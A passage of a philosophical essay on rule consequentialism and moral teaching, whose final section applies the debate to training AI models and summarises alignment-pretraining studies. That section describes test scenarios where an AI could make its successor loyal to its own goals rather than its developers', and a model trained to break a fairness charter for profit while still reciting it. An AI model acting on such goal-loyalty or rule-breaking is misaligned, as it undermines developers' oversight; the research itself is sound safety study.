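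The easy answer relies on a common kind of comparison, though it may look like a cheat because those parents needed parents who held the code too, and no society has always held the ideal code. Someone who wants to know whether Finnish or Spanish is harder for a child to learn will imagine one child with Finnish parents and another with Spanish parents. She doesn't have to explain how the first Finnish speakers learned Finnish, or count the effort of getting everyone in Madrid to speak it.

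The comparison with languages shows only that it makes sense to ask about untaught children. If Finnish turned out to be easier to teach them than Spanish, nobody would think that people in Madrid do wrong by speaking Spanish. But Hooker uses his ranking of moral codes to determine which acts are wrong, so he still needs his argument that unjustified beliefs should not influence the choice of code.

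If the teachers hold the code they teach, the ideal code must also be one that its followers can pass on. Mulgan points out that children learn morality in a small circle of close relationships. Parents who had internalized a completely impartial code would have no special concern for their own children, and might see no reason to spend ten years patiently teaching them not to grab. Such a code could be hard to teach because the teachers followed it. In most other cases, sincere teachers probably make a code easier to teach.

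### Ranking codes by the results of teaching them

Several rule consequentialists have made teaching central to the theory, though largely to solve a different problem. Hooker's acceptance formulation ranks codes by what happens when most people have internalized them, whereas a teaching formulation ranks them by what happens when people teach them to everyone, regardless of how well the teaching succeeds.

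Hooker's formulation and the teaching formulation differ in what the philosopher stipulates and what he must predict. Teaching leads people to accept a code, accepting it leads them to comply with it, and their compliance produces most of the benefits. Early rule consequentialists stipulated that people comply. Hooker stipulates that people accept the code, then works out the costs of getting them to accept it and the benefits that follow. Supporters of teaching formulations stipulate only that people teach the code, and try to predict everything after that.

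This can change which code comes out best. Imagine a lenient code that most children accept after ordinary lessons, and a demanding one that many of them resist:

| | Cost of teaching | Share who internalize the code | Value of the results | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient code, ordinary teaching | 10 | 90% | 90 | 80 |
| Demanding code, ordinary teaching | 10 | 60% | 95 | 85 |
| Demanding code, intensive teaching | 40 | 90% | 110 | 70 |

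If 90 per cent of people have to internalize each code, the lenient one scores higher, 80 to 70. If we compare the best results that teaching could achieve, the demanding one scores higher, 85 to 80, even though 40 per cent of people don't internalize it.

Smith makes a similar point about what she calls the teaching generation, which chooses its teaching methods as well as its code and so has some control over how many people accept the code. In her example, Code E would do more good than Code F if each had full acceptance, but Code F does more good at roughly 75 per cent acceptance than Code E does at any level. A sensible teaching generation would choose Code F and aim for about 75 per cent. Smith therefore proposes comparing codes at the level of acceptance where each does the most good.

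In *Solving Rule-Consequentialism's Acceptance Rate Problem*, Timothy Miller (2016) criticizes both Smith's proposal and Hooker's fixed rate because they involve stipulating a rate of acceptance. In *From Compliance, to Acceptance, to Teaching*, he argues that the usual case for acceptance formulations rests on the mistaken assumption that compliance is the only alternative. He thinks the advantages that supporters claimed for acceptance favour teaching instead.

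Paulson attributes to him the argument that we should start with teaching because the same state of mind can have different causes. A thousand children might end up equally honest after gentle encouragement or after years of beatings. We can't tell from their honesty alone what it cost to teach them. Hooker can answer that he counts the teaching cost anyway. But he has to say which method he is counting, and that requirement is harder to overlook in a theory that starts with the method.

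Another advantage of a teaching formulation concerns conflicts between rules. Hooker says that people with a good moral education will feel more strongly about some rules than others, which helps them decide what to do when, for example, keeping a promise would mean letting someone get hurt. Ben Eggleston objected that Hooker equates forming a conscience with internalizing the code, so Hooker can't appeal to conscience for guidance beyond the code. Timothy Miller suggests that a teaching formulation makes room for this guidance. Good teachers can give children a sense of what matters most without writing it into the rules.

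The philosopher Dale Miller proposed "uniform moral education" in 2021. He compares codes by the results of teaching each one to everyone in a group except people with significant cognitive or motivational impairments. Some pupils will misunderstand the code and others won't care about it. He counts these failures in the results without stipulating how many there are. Hooker sees the appeal of this, and adds in the encyclopedia entry that teaching a code to everyone fits well with the idea that a moral code should be public knowledge.

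However, Hooker also says that a teaching formulation must include enough teaching for enough people to internalize the rules, so that they can cooperate and feel secure. "Enough people" is a rough acceptance rate. A supporter of the teaching formulation could drop this requirement and rely on the calculation alone, since a code that hardly anyone accepted would seldom do much good.

### The next generation and each new generation

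Mulgan's version raises the problem of the teachers most directly. Mulgan's central question in *How should utilitarians think about the future?* (2017) is which moral code we should teach the next generation. He idealizes only our teaching. We imagine that we really try to teach a code, then predict how actual people would respond, including those who would ignore the harder parts.

Hooker's phrase "each new generation" refers to any generation of untaught children, whenever they live, as long as human nature and the cost of moral education stay roughly the same. "The next generation" refers to the children of people alive now, who have particular parents and will face particular problems, perhaps including a damaged climate.

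Specifying when the new generation lives is useful when circumstances are changing. In his work on reproductive freedom, Mulgan argues that we are too uncertain about the next generation's circumstances to give them a detailed code, and should teach them flexible general rules instead. This argument makes most sense if the theory is about particular people with a particular future.

Supposing that particular people do the teaching is more awkward. In the sexist society, consider a compromise code under which husbands keep the final say but must consult their wives. With sincere teachers, this code would be better than the sexist one by 6 units per generation, compared with 10 for full equality. But the present adults would find the compromise much easier to teach than equality, so their reluctance would reduce this benefit by only 3 units in the first generation, and the loss would halve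 with each generation after that. The compromise is then ahead of the sexist code by 3 in the first generation, while equality is behind it by 4. In total, equality doesn't overtake the compromise until the sixth generation. If "we" are these adults, and they can't see more than a century ahead, they should teach the compromise, which includes teaching their daughters to be content with being consulted.

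In the 2009 paper, Mulgan says he usually put the question in terms of "we" for ease of presentation, and admits that this may be deceptive. His focus is on how teachable the code is, "not on our ability to teach". He also declines to ask what it would cost to teach the code to adults who have internalized a different one, and says that this gives his theory "a potential for radical innovation". He thus borrows Hooker's new-generation assumption and, by setting aside our ability to teach, extends it from the learners to the teachers.

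It is not clear that Mulgan can combine this with everything else he says. He rejects mass indoctrination from the centre and assumes that children learn morality in the normal way, from their families, teachers and the wider culture. But for the next generation, the wider culture consists of people who hold the old code. If those people do the teaching, their beliefs will affect how well it goes. If Mulgan replaces them with ideal teachers, the next generation is no longer learning in the normal way. He can avoid the problem by supposing that the wider culture already accepts the new code, but this is Hooker's established practice, and "the next generation" no longer refers to a generation at a particular time.

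The literal question still matters to people who have to answer it. Mulgan allows for narrower versions in which "we" are professional educators and "the next generation" is their current students. A head teacher planning lessons on equality has to consider what parents will say at home and whether her own staff believe in the lessons. These costs matter to her, and Hooker agrees that displacement costs matter to the campaigner for religious toleration, whose position is similar.

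### How a learner takes over from a teacher

Paulson's account of internalization suggests that children can't learn moral rules the way they learn the dates of battles, which a teacher can pass on without being interested in them. He describes internalization as a process in which the learner gradually takes over the teacher's job. If he is right, teachers' beliefs matter more in teaching moral rules than in teaching dates.

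When an adult teaches a small child to swing a baseball bat, the adult gives instructions and moves the child's hands into place. Children of two or three often repeat such instructions aloud while doing something else. At four or five they begin to follow the instructions they give themselves, because they can now switch between the roles of teacher and pupil. Soon they are instructing other children. Later they give themselves the instructions silently, and with enough practice they stop needing them, because they see at once what the situation requires. Paulson gives his own music reading as an example of this process half finished. He can work out the notes by reciting the rules, but he can't sight-read.

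He thinks moral rules work the same way, with an added emotional element. A charity's treasurer who is tempted to take some of the money may imagine a stern lecture like the ones he got as a child. He imagines the lecturer's indignation too, and when he turns it on himself, he feels a pang of conscience. Other writers had listed this pang as a sign of internalization without explaining it.

Paulson concludes that rule consequentialists should compare codes by the results of teaching them. If internalization is the later part of teaching, he sees no principled reason to single it out. Most adults never finish the process, since they still have to talk themselves out of things. He admits that the argument isn't decisive. An acceptance theorist already counts teaching costs, and could say that Paulson has merely widened "internalization" to include teaching. Paulson suggests that the dispute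 may matter less than its participants believe, if they are clear about which process they mean.

His account matters more for the problem of the teachers. If children learn a rule by imagining the teacher's reactions, a teacher with the wrong reactions will teach the wrong rule. A father can read his daughter a leaflet about equality, but if he gets angry only when she contradicts her brother, she will probably remember the anger. The extra cost of using unconverted teachers could therefore be large.

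Paulson says that older children stop tying a rule to one authority and come to think of it as something anyone could invoke, so a child can also learn from an aunt or a schoolteacher. Adults usually tell children what a moral rule is for, too, which lets the children notice when it fails to serve its purpose. Paulson thinks people can improve a code a little in each generation this way and pass on the improved version.

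Gradual improvement could explain how teachers come to hold the ideal code, and its total cost might be low. Suppose the cost of teaching children a code different from your own grows with the square of the difference. A change of 10 in one generation costs 100, while five changes of 2 cost 4 each, for a total of 20. If the cost grew in proportion to the difference, going slowly would save nothing, and several generations would have lived under a worse code than necessary. Paulson helps to explain where Hooker's teachers might come from, but producing them has a cost in either case, and Hooker still needs his other arguments for leaving that cost out.

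### Whether teaching formulations still need the assumption

Sauchelli sees little difference between Hooker and Mulgan on demandingness. Both rely on how hard it is to get ordinary people to take up a code, and he raises the same doubts about how hard this is and why it should limit our obligations. Elsewhere he argues more generally that teaching formulations are no better than acceptance formulations, given certain requirements that rule consequentialism should ideally meet.

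On displacement costs, at least, he seems to be right. In Hooker's statement of the teaching formulation, we compare the results of teaching each code "to everyone". That includes the adults in the sexist society, and teaching them that women and men are equals means getting them to give up what they already believe. A philosopher who wants to leave out this cost has to add that the learners hold no code yet. Mulgan adds it by asking about the next generation and setting aside the re-education of adults, so his theory needs the new-generation assumption as much as Hooker's does.

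Tobia makes a parallel complaint about attempts to calculate how many people would accept a code instead of stipulating the number. He says that they only move the problem of partial acceptance elsewhere, and that rule consequentialists also have to choose assumptions about how people will teach and enforce the rules. Those assumptions have to include what the teachers themselves believe. An acceptance theorist can leave this vague, because he starts with people who have already internalized the code and subtracts the cost of teaching it. Someone who starts with the teaching has to describe it, including who the teachers are.

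Dale Miller has particular reason to settle the matter, because he lets the ideal code vary between cultures and over time. The natural teachers of a code for Mississippi in 1960 are the adults who lived there then. If he takes them as they were, their racism makes a non-racist code harder to teach. If he supposes instead that they grew up with the code, he can still tailor it to the state's climate, wealth and industries, but he has to imagine a Mississippi with a different past.

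## Following the ideal code among people raised on another

Hooker imagines a society in which everyone grew up on the ideal code, but he uses that code to judge what people do in real societies. Suppose a white schoolteacher in a segregated Mississippi town in 1955 teaches a class of white nine-year-olds. Their history book says that slaves were mostly content and that both races are happier apart. She knows this is false, but the parents and the school board grew up believing it.

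She could teach the book as it stands, or tell the children openly that segregation is unjust. She could also skip the worst chapters, read the class stories with admirable Black characters, and say nothing about segregation unless someone asks. Suppose these choices would have the following results, in units of well-being, compared with dropping the subject altogether:

| | In a town where 90 per cent hold the ideal code | In her town |
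|---|---|---|
| Teach the book | −20 | −4 |
| Teach equality openly | 20 | −10 |
| Teach equality quietly | 8 | 5 |

If she taught the lesson openly, the parents in her town would have her dismissed within a week, and the board would replace her with someone who believed the book. Several children would also be beaten for repeating the lesson at home.

In a town that already lived by the ideal code, teachers would presumably teach equality openly, since the next generation must learn it from someone. But if the ideal code therefore requires open lessons, the schoolteacher must do something harmful, and she acts wrongly if she helps in the quieter way. This illustrates the ideal-world objection. Rule consequentialists choose rules for a world where nearly everyone accepts them, and following those rules can do harm where few people accept them.

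### Opponents raised on a different code

The best-known example is Derek Parfit's. If everyone obeyed a rule against using violence, the world would be peaceful, but where there are murderers, people who obeyed it could not defend anyone. Podgorski (2018), in *Wouldn’t it be Nice?*, explains that a rule consequentialist who considers only universal compliance faces an even worse problem. A rule to avoid violence until somebody else starts it, and then to kill everyone within reach, would be just as good as pacifism, because nobody would start the violence. Other theories have similar trouble, including, according to Rumbold (2024) in *The ideal worlds objection*, a version of Kant's ethics and T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which judges acts by principles that nobody could reasonably reject.

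Hooker judges a code by supposing that 90 per cent of people accept it. This deals with pacifism fairly well, because the code then needs rules for responding to the violent people who remain. But a code chosen this way doesn't prepare anyone for a town where nearly everybody rejects it.

The new-generation assumption widens this gap. In Hooker's comparison, the people who reject the ideal code are those whose moral education failed, and none of them grew up on a rival code. But the schoolteacher's opponents have strong consciences and think she is the one corrupting children.

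So lowering the percentage of people assumed to accept the code would not be enough. Ridge averages a code's results over every level of acceptance, including 5 per cent. But if the learners are untaught children, the other 95 per cent will still be people who failed to learn the ideal code, not people who learned to believe in segregation. The difference matters because a selfish father may not care what his son hears in a history lesson, whereas a sincere segregationist will complain to the school.

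Hooker cannot fix the rule that teachers must teach equality openly by adding an exception for towns where most parents grew up on a racist code. No such town exists in the world where he compares codes, so the ideal code would leave this exception out, just as it leaves out one for restaurant owners with racist neighbours. His test ignores local racism both when it would excuse wrongdoing and when it would be a reason for caution.

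A better reply is that the ideal code need not include so specific a rule about history lessons. The time and effort needed to teach a code favour a short one made up of general rules, such as to be honest, to keep promises and to do good for others. A rule to do good would let the schoolteacher consider how parents will react, as people in any society sometimes have to. She could then teach quietly without breaking any rule.

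This works until it conflicts with one of the stricter rules. Suppose the headmaster asks whether she is following the book. The rule against lying outranks the general duty to do good, and telling the truth would end her quiet lessons.

### The rule to prevent disaster

Hooker's reply to such cases relies on the rule to prevent disasters, which overrides the rest of the ideal code. In his 2020 chapter, he gives a death or long-lasting misery as examples of disasters that would justify breaking a minor promise. If the headmaster's friends would burn down a Black family's house on hearing of her lessons, she should lie to him.

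According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the rule applies only when lying would have far greater expected value than not lying, and what counts as a disaster may depend on the rule one would have to break. Preventing a given harm might justify a lie but not an assault. Hooker admits that the theory may need to be clearer about this. The encyclopedia cites Fiona Woollard's argument that such vagueness does not weaken rule consequentialism, and she seems right that we can often recognize a disaster without an exact threshold.

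The schoolteacher's difficulty is with harms that clearly fall below any reasonable threshold. Suppose telling the headmaster the truth would do 12 units of harm, and she may lie only to prevent at least 50. She then has to tell the truth. If forty teachers across the state are in the same position, their honesty does 480 units of harm altogether, although none of them could prevent a disaster by lying.

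Lowering the threshold to 12 would let her lie, but it would also let many other people lie for modest gains, and everyone would have a little less reason to trust what others say. At a threshold of zero, the rule would require people to do whatever had the best results, and rule consequentialism would require the same acts as act consequentialism. The threshold therefore has to be high enough that preventing some real harms would not justify lying.

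Hooker accepts such losses elsewhere, as when you tell your boss that you left work early. His usual defence is that we all benefit from being able to rely on each other's word. That defence has some force here too, since the headmaster is relying on her word. But it would not support a rule requiring open lessons. Such a rule does good mainly because other teachers give the same lessons and parents support them, and her town has no such practice for her to sustain.

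The teacher also makes a sacrifice, and Hooker's code requires only limited sacrifices for others. David Lyons objected in 1965 that it is unfair to make someone bear the burden of a useful rule when other people ignore it and her own compliance achieves nothing. Hooker reports that Parfit answered a later version of this objection by saying that the best rules would include one against making sacrifices that do no good. That rule would excuse a teacher whose lessons nobody heard, but not one who changed a single child's mind and lost her career for it, which is the more likely case.

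### The costs of laws, lessons and campaigns

Hooker leaves displacement costs out when he ranks codes, but people who want to end segregation still have to deal with them, because particular laws, lessons and campaigns produce them.

Suppose a school district has twelve year groups, and segregation does 1 unit of harm to each of them every year. The board could integrate all the schools at once, which would cause 60 units of harm through protests, threats and unhappiness. Or it could integrate one year group each year, starting now. Resistance would then cause 25 units of harm, but 11 groups would still be segregated in the first year, 10 in the second and so on, which adds 66 units. Immediate integration is better because it does 60 units of harm in total, compared with 91 for gradual integration. If resistance to immediate integration caused 100 units of harm instead, gradual integration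 would be better.

Displacement costs can therefore affect how quickly the board should act, but they do not make segregation permissible. They don't favour keeping it for long either, because it does 12 units of harm every year and within nine years would be worse than either plan. The comparison between the plans also depends on whose losses count for more. Suppose harm to the Black children counts double because they are the worst off, as Hooker's priority for the worst off might suggest. Gradual integration then does 25 + 132 = 157 units of harm, and immediate integration is better even when the resistance does 100.

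The ideal code would need rules for this kind of reform even in a society that already lived by it, since Hooker allows the code to change over time. According to the encyclopedia, people should change the status quo only if doing so has greater expected value than keeping it. It would be strange to apply that advice to an actual town without considering how people there would react to the change.

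But rules of reform that suit a society of like-minded people may not suit the schoolteacher. Where 90 per cent of people accept the code, their refusal to eat with a man who turns away Black customers isolates him, and he may think again. If the schoolteacher refused to eat with everyone who approved of segregation, she would isolate herself.

She would do better to follow the general rule to do good for others, which would let her consider how much anger a lesson will cause and who will suffer for it. The town's racism would then affect which lessons she should give. Her answer might differ from a Michigan teacher's, but both would be following the same rule in different circumstances. Since the stricter rules override the rule to do good, the parents' anger could not justify telling the children that Black people are inferior, unless refusing would lead to a disaster.

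In Book IV of *The Methods of Ethics*, Henry Sidgwick has the utilitarian reformer start from the morality people already have. This reformer must count displacement costs from the outset, because every improvement changes something people believe. Hooker starts with the code that would be best for untaught children and considers the town's beliefs only when he asks how the town might come to adopt that code. The two reformers might well recommend the same lessons, but the schoolteacher who follows Hooker can say that segregation was wrong all along, even if she has to work against it slowly.

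Hooker thinks moral rules should be suitable for everyone to know about. This does not require the teacher to announce her opinions, since a rule to be tactful when openness would do harm can itself be public. But she could rely less on secrecy, because parents who knew that teachers followed such a rule would start checking the storybooks.

### Judging acts by distant worlds

Podgorski thinks defenders of rule consequentialism have misunderstood the ideal-world objection. They blame the problem on unrealistic levels of acceptance and try to choose better ones. He argues that the objection affects every theory on which what an individual should do depends on the value of worlds that differ from ours in more than her own choices.

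To show this, he imagines "utility landmines", devices that do nothing until some very specific condition holds. A good mine then pours out endless happiness, while a bad one pours out misery and destroys the universe. Some mines are duds, which means that nothing you do could set them off or force other people to take trouble over them. Podgorski proposes three constraints on any plausible moral theory:

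1. You must not set off a bad mine if you can avoid it without doing something even worse.
2. You must not fail to set off a good mine when doing so has no comparable moral cost.
3. What you ought to do does not generally depend on which duds exist.

Suppose a good mine will produce wonderful results if 90 per cent of people internalize a rule to do a jumping jack at noon, and a bad mine will destroy the universe if anyone does a jumping jack at noon while fewer people have internalized the rule. Hardly anyone has internalized it. Hooker's formula still puts the rule in the ideal code, because the results at 90 per cent would be so good. The schoolteacher must therefore do her jumping jack and destroy the universe, which violates the first constraint. If we replace the bad mine with a second good mine that goes off only when nobody does a jumping jack, she violates the second constraint by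 obeying the rule. The original good mine determines what she ought to do even though she cannot set it off, because she cannot get 90 per cent of humanity to accept the rule.

The rule to prevent disaster doesn't help, because Podgorski can stipulate that the good mine goes off only if people internalize the jumping-jack rule without exceptions. A code that made an exception for disasters would lose all that happiness and rank lower.

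Hooker can reply that we have no evidence of such mines, so they don't affect the expected value of actual codes. Podgorski answers that the mines only exaggerate something familiar. The peace that would follow if everyone were a pacifist is like a good mine that nobody can set off alone, and so are the 20 units that open lessons would produce in a town that believed in equality. The schoolteacher can't create such a town, and it is hard to see why its happiness should affect what she tells her class.

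His third constraint directly challenges the new-generation assumption, since how easily children would learn a code in a world without segregationists is a fact about a distant world. But such facts sometimes seem relevant. If a segregationist says that Black and white people cannot live together, it is reasonable to ask how children would get on if nobody had taught them to live apart. The answer would help us judge whether segregation is defensible, even if it didn't help the schoolteacher decide how to oppose it.

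Podgorski allows for this distinction. He says we may evaluate distant worlds to assess an institution or practice, as long as we do not infer that individuals may act as though it existed. Hooker's ranking could then identify the code the town ought to have. This would not satisfy Hooker, because he wants the ranking to determine which acts are wrong.

He could instead look for a version that gives some weight to the agent's actual situation, but Podgorski argues that this leads to a dilemma. If we rank rules by the results of compliance, and a rule's results in the schoolteacher's exact circumstances can decide its ranking, we can always improve the rule by adding "except in these circumstances, where you should do whatever has the best results". Repeating this for every situation turns the theory into act consequentialism. If her circumstances are only one consideration among many, large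 enough effects in distant worlds can still outweigh them. Hooker avoids the first problem because such exceptions would be hard to teach, but he still faces the second.

### Counting only what actually happens

In *Solving the ideal worlds problem*, Caleb Perl (2021) accepts much of this criticism but thinks that rule consequentialism can survive without imaginary worlds. On his "Patterned View", we judge each rule by all the actual good and bad caused by acts that the rule classifies as right. The best rules by this measure determine what we ought to do. Rules must also be general, so they cannot make an exception for a particular person by name.

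Perl's main example is a sheriff who could save five people from a lynch mob by framing one innocent man. Framing him would save a net four lives, and one secret injustice would not destroy public trust in the courts. But that trust exists because many officials hold fair trials, so a rule requiring fair trials gets credit for it, while a rule permitting the sheriff's plan gets credit only for the lives such plans save. If the trust is worth more than those lives, the sheriff must not frame anyone. Podgorski's duds make no difference, since they never cause anything.

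This view handles the schoolteacher's case well. It counts in favour of a rule of racial equality the good that equal treatment has done wherever people have practised it, including after 1955. It therefore implies that segregation was already wrong when she was teaching.

Perl's view also does without the new-generation assumption. An editor asked him about a society whose extreme efforts to instil a rule do more harm than the rule later does good. Perl replied that acts which follow the rule could still be right, although it was wrong to instil it. Hooker similarly separates the ideal code from campaigns to spread it, but Perl applies the separation to teaching costs as well as displacement costs, so he doesn't need to decide who the learners are. However, he loses Hooker's main reason for thinking that morality requires only limited sacrifices of us, and he admits that his view faces the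 usual objections about demandingness.

A more serious problem arises if a better practice never exists. Perl considers a society that will always give out jobs through patronage, though hiring on merit would be much better. A general practice of merit hiring never exists there, so it does no actual good, and Perl relies instead on a rule to choose greater benefits over lesser ones in each case. If no society ever treated the races equally, a restaurant owner's duty to serve a Black family would depend on whether serving them did more good that evening, and thirty furious customers might outweigh one humiliated family. The customers' racism would help make it right to turn the family away, which is the kind of influence Hooker wanted to exclude.

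Perl suggests we might also count practices with a reasonable chance of coming to exist. This would usually give the right answer about the restaurant, but it would again make what we ought to do depend on things that may never happen.

Judging rules by their actual results can also give the wrong answer. Suppose open lessons about equality have done much good in a hundred northern towns. Those results count strongly in favour of the rule requiring the lessons, although following it in the schoolteacher's town would do harm. At least one critic has argued on similar grounds that Perl's view does not escape the ideal-world objection. Perl could favour a rule with an exception for hostile towns, but he would have to show that the actual results support the exception, and too few lessons may have been given in such towns to tell.

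### The purpose of morality and the value of virtue

David Copp defended rule consequentialism against the same objection in 2020. As Hooker describes Copp's account, the purpose of morality is to give people dispositions that let them live together with little conflict, meet their needs and cooperate on projects they care about. The ideal code is one that would serve this purpose at least as well as any other if it were the society's shared code.

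This explains why we might evaluate codes as things people share, instead of adding up the results of separate acts. Susan Wolf makes the related point that someone can think the purpose of morality is the greatest good without making that good the purpose of her own life. Hooker agrees with both of them about what morality is, but says our moral convictions must support this conception before it can support rule consequentialism.

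It helps to explain what is wrong with the town's code, which may prevent conflict among white people but does not meet the needs of Black people. It is less clear that it tells the schoolteacher what to do. If a code is good because of what it achieves when people share it, she may achieve none of this by following it alone. She needs a further reason to follow it in her town, and Hooker's is that she should act in ways she can defend impartially.

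Jussi Suikkanen gives up the claim that the ideal code directly determines which acts are wrong. He combines act and rule consequentialism by using the code to explain which character traits are virtues. On his view, a trait is a virtue if it would do good among people who shared it and is desirable for its owner and others in actual circumstances. An act is right if no alternative would produce more value relative to the agent. This value includes the good the act does for everyone and the value, relative to her, of acting from a virtue.

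Suikkanen can therefore condemn the fatal jumping jack. A readiness to do one at noon might be useful where everyone shared it, but it isn't desirable where it only causes harm, so it isn't a virtue. He can also say that a surgeon should not kill one patient to save five, because refusing expresses a virtue that has more value, relative to the surgeon, than the additional lives.

The schoolteacher's choice depends on how much such virtues are worth. Quiet lessons do 5 units of good, and open ones do 10 units of harm. If open lessons alone would express the virtue of candour, they would be right as long as expressing it was worth more than 15 units relative to her. Suikkanen acknowledges that his theory does not fix these weights. If virtue counts for very little, the theory gives nearly the same answers as act consequentialism, and if it counts for a great deal, nearly the same as rule consequentialism.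 He proposes setting the weights by testing them against our convictions about cases.

This gives the schoolteacher more freedom to adapt to her town, which is an advantage over Hooker's theory. But it gives the restaurant owner the same freedom. His customers' anger is a loss of well-being, so serving the Black family is right only if the benefit to them and the value of acting fairly outweigh that loss. With enough angry customers, he could be right to turn the family away, unless fairness has so much weight that the number of customers hardly matters.

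## Whether a newly trained AI model starts without a moral code

The schoolteacher's pupils in Mississippi had learned about race at home long before she opened the history book. An AI model trained from scratch seems more like the pupils Hooker imagines, since it has no parents and has never lived among segregationists. If so, giving it a moral code involves teaching costs but no displacement costs.

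Hooker writes about human children and does not compare them to AI models, but some AI researchers compare their work to bringing up children. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) point out that adults introduce children to violence and injustice gradually and with explanations, and they prepared a model's training text on the same principle.

### From random numbers to an assistant

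A language model is a very large set of numbers that determine how it responds to text. The numbers start out random, and at that point the model has no moral code. But it isn't much like Hooker's children, because it cannot understand a rule and doesn't have a child's preference for its mother over other people.

Training usually goes through these stages:

1. In pretraining, the model gets the beginning of a document, such as a news article or a forum conversation, and predicts what comes next. The training software then adjusts the numbers to improve the prediction, and repeats this for an enormous quantity of text.
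2. Many developers add midtraining, which works in the same way but uses a smaller amount of carefully chosen text.
3. Post-training often begins with sample conversations in which an assistant gives good answers. The model learns to imitate them.
4. The developers then make some kinds of answer more likely, either by showing the model pairs of answers with the better one marked, or by having it attempt tasks and rewarding success. The second method is called reinforcement learning.

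Explicit lessons about how an assistant should behave come mostly in post-training, which is a small part of a model's training. For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained their models on 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and midtrained them on another 50 billion. The sample conversations used in post-training came to about 4 billion tokens, less than one per cent of the total, and about 7 per cent of those conversations concerned safety.

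### Dispositions before post-training

The pretraining text includes sermons, court judgments, advice columns and racist pamphlets. Predicting all of this well requires a good idea of what people think is right and wrong. But that is different from sharing their views, and a pretrained model can continue the sermon or the pamphlet equally well.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Anthropic's *persona selection model* explains that predicting text accurately includes writing realistic dialogue between people. On this theory, a pretrained model resembles a child who has heard thousands of adults argue about morality and has not yet sided with any of them.

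Even so, a newly trained model may be more inclined towards some moral codes than others. Maini and colleagues gave two models the beginnings of harmful texts before any post-training. A model pretrained on ordinary web text produced harmful continuations for 44 per cent of them. The figure was 11 per cent for a model whose pretraining text had included explanations of why such content is harmful and dialogues in which an assistant refuses harmful requests. Since neither model had been post-trained, the difference must have come from pretraining.

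Tice and colleagues looked for more specific dispositions. They told pretrained models that they were AI assistants and gave them 4,174 situations with a choice between two actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. A model pretrained on ordinary text chose the bad option in 45 per cent of the questions based on articles. Random guessing would give 50 per cent, so this rate is weak evidence by itself. How much the rate changed when the researchers changed the pretraining text is better evidence.

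### Changing the pretraining text

Tice and colleagues compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters each, small by current standards. They removed most discussion of AI from one model's training text. They added invented documents to the training text of two others, making up about one per cent of the total. In these documents, AIs faced difficult choices and behaved either badly or well. The table shows how often each pretrained model chose the bad option.

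| Pretraining text | Questions based on articles | Questions based on textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The invented documents described situations like those in the article questions, so the first column could partly reflect memorized answers. But the researchers wrote no documents for the textbook questions, and the stories of well-behaved AIs helped just as much on those. The stories of badly behaved AIs made no difference on the textbook questions.

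The benefit also lasted. After all the models had gone through the same post-training, and with an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on ordinary text still chose badly 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the one that had learned from stories of good AIs. More surprisingly, the model that had learned from stories of bad AIs ended up better than the one pretrained on ordinary text, perhaps because it is easier to train a model out of behaviour it has already learned to recognize. Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one training run per mixture, and choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well in a long, complicated task. Still, the results are hard to explain if pretraining leaves a model morally blank.

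A developer might try to produce Hooker's untaught child by removing every objectionable text from the training data. Maini and colleagues tried something close to this with models of 1.7 billion parameters. They used GPT-4 and other models to score text for safety, and pretrained one model only on the safest part. After post-training, they trained each model further on school mathematics, which tends to weaken safety training, and then measured how often it complied with harmful requests.

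| Pretraining text | Harmful requests the model complied with |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten unsafe text | 33.6% |
| The same, with examples of refusing harmful requests | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education | 20.0% |

The sheltered model did worst. Maini and colleagues think this was because it had never seen anything harmful and so had not learned how to respond. Rewriting the harmful text worked better. For example, a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation in which a child who has seen the picture asks about it and a parent explains what racism did to people. Adding the moral education, which consisted of articles about why various requests were harmful, improved the results further.

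*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) also reports a set of experiments in which models picked up unsafe behaviour even from safe text. Neither removing nor rewriting text stopped them from acting on it, but adding regular reflections on whether the preceding text was safe did.

A developer who wants a well-behaved model has little reason to aim for a morally blank one, and ordinary filters don't produce one. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that Beam's developers removed duplicates, sexual material and sensitive personal information from the model's pretraining text. A newspaper editorial against racial equality would pass all of these filters.

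### Knowing a code without following it

The dispositions a model gets from documents can be shallow. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a world in which AI clerks assign trading crews to voyages. In midtraining, they gave a model 190 million tokens about a charter that assigns the work by fair rules, regardless of price. They then trained it on 8,192 examples in which the fairest crew was also the cheapest, so the examples did not show whether fairness or price mattered.

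When fairness and price later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. The rate fell to 13 per cent when the researchers replaced 164 of the examples with ones in which the clerk broke the charter to choose the cheaper crew. The model could still recite the charter, and it said it preferred following rules over making a profit about as often as before. In Hooker's terms, it knew the code but had not internalized it.

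The charter also had rules that none of the later examples illustrated. One model followed these rules 19 per cent of the time without the midtraining and 53 per cent of the time with it, so it learned something from the documents but did not follow the rules reliably. Baines and colleagues report similarly mixed results elsewhere, including in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, where the effects tended to disappear when the models learned to reason through problems.

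Post-training can also have broad effects. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for showing beneficial traits in realistic situations. The models' behaviour improved on dozens of tests, including in areas that the training had not covered. A model seems to acquire moral tendencies in pretraining, but to have nothing as settled as an adult's moral code until post-training.

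The timing of good examples seems to matter less for models than for children, whose moral education few parents would leave until just before adulthood. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding the stories of good AIs only in the last one per cent of training before post-training. That model chose badly 15.2 per cent of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2 per cent for a model that had seen such stories throughout. However, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) found advantages in starting within the first fifth of pretraining, though it measured safety differently.

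### Four moral codes for one model

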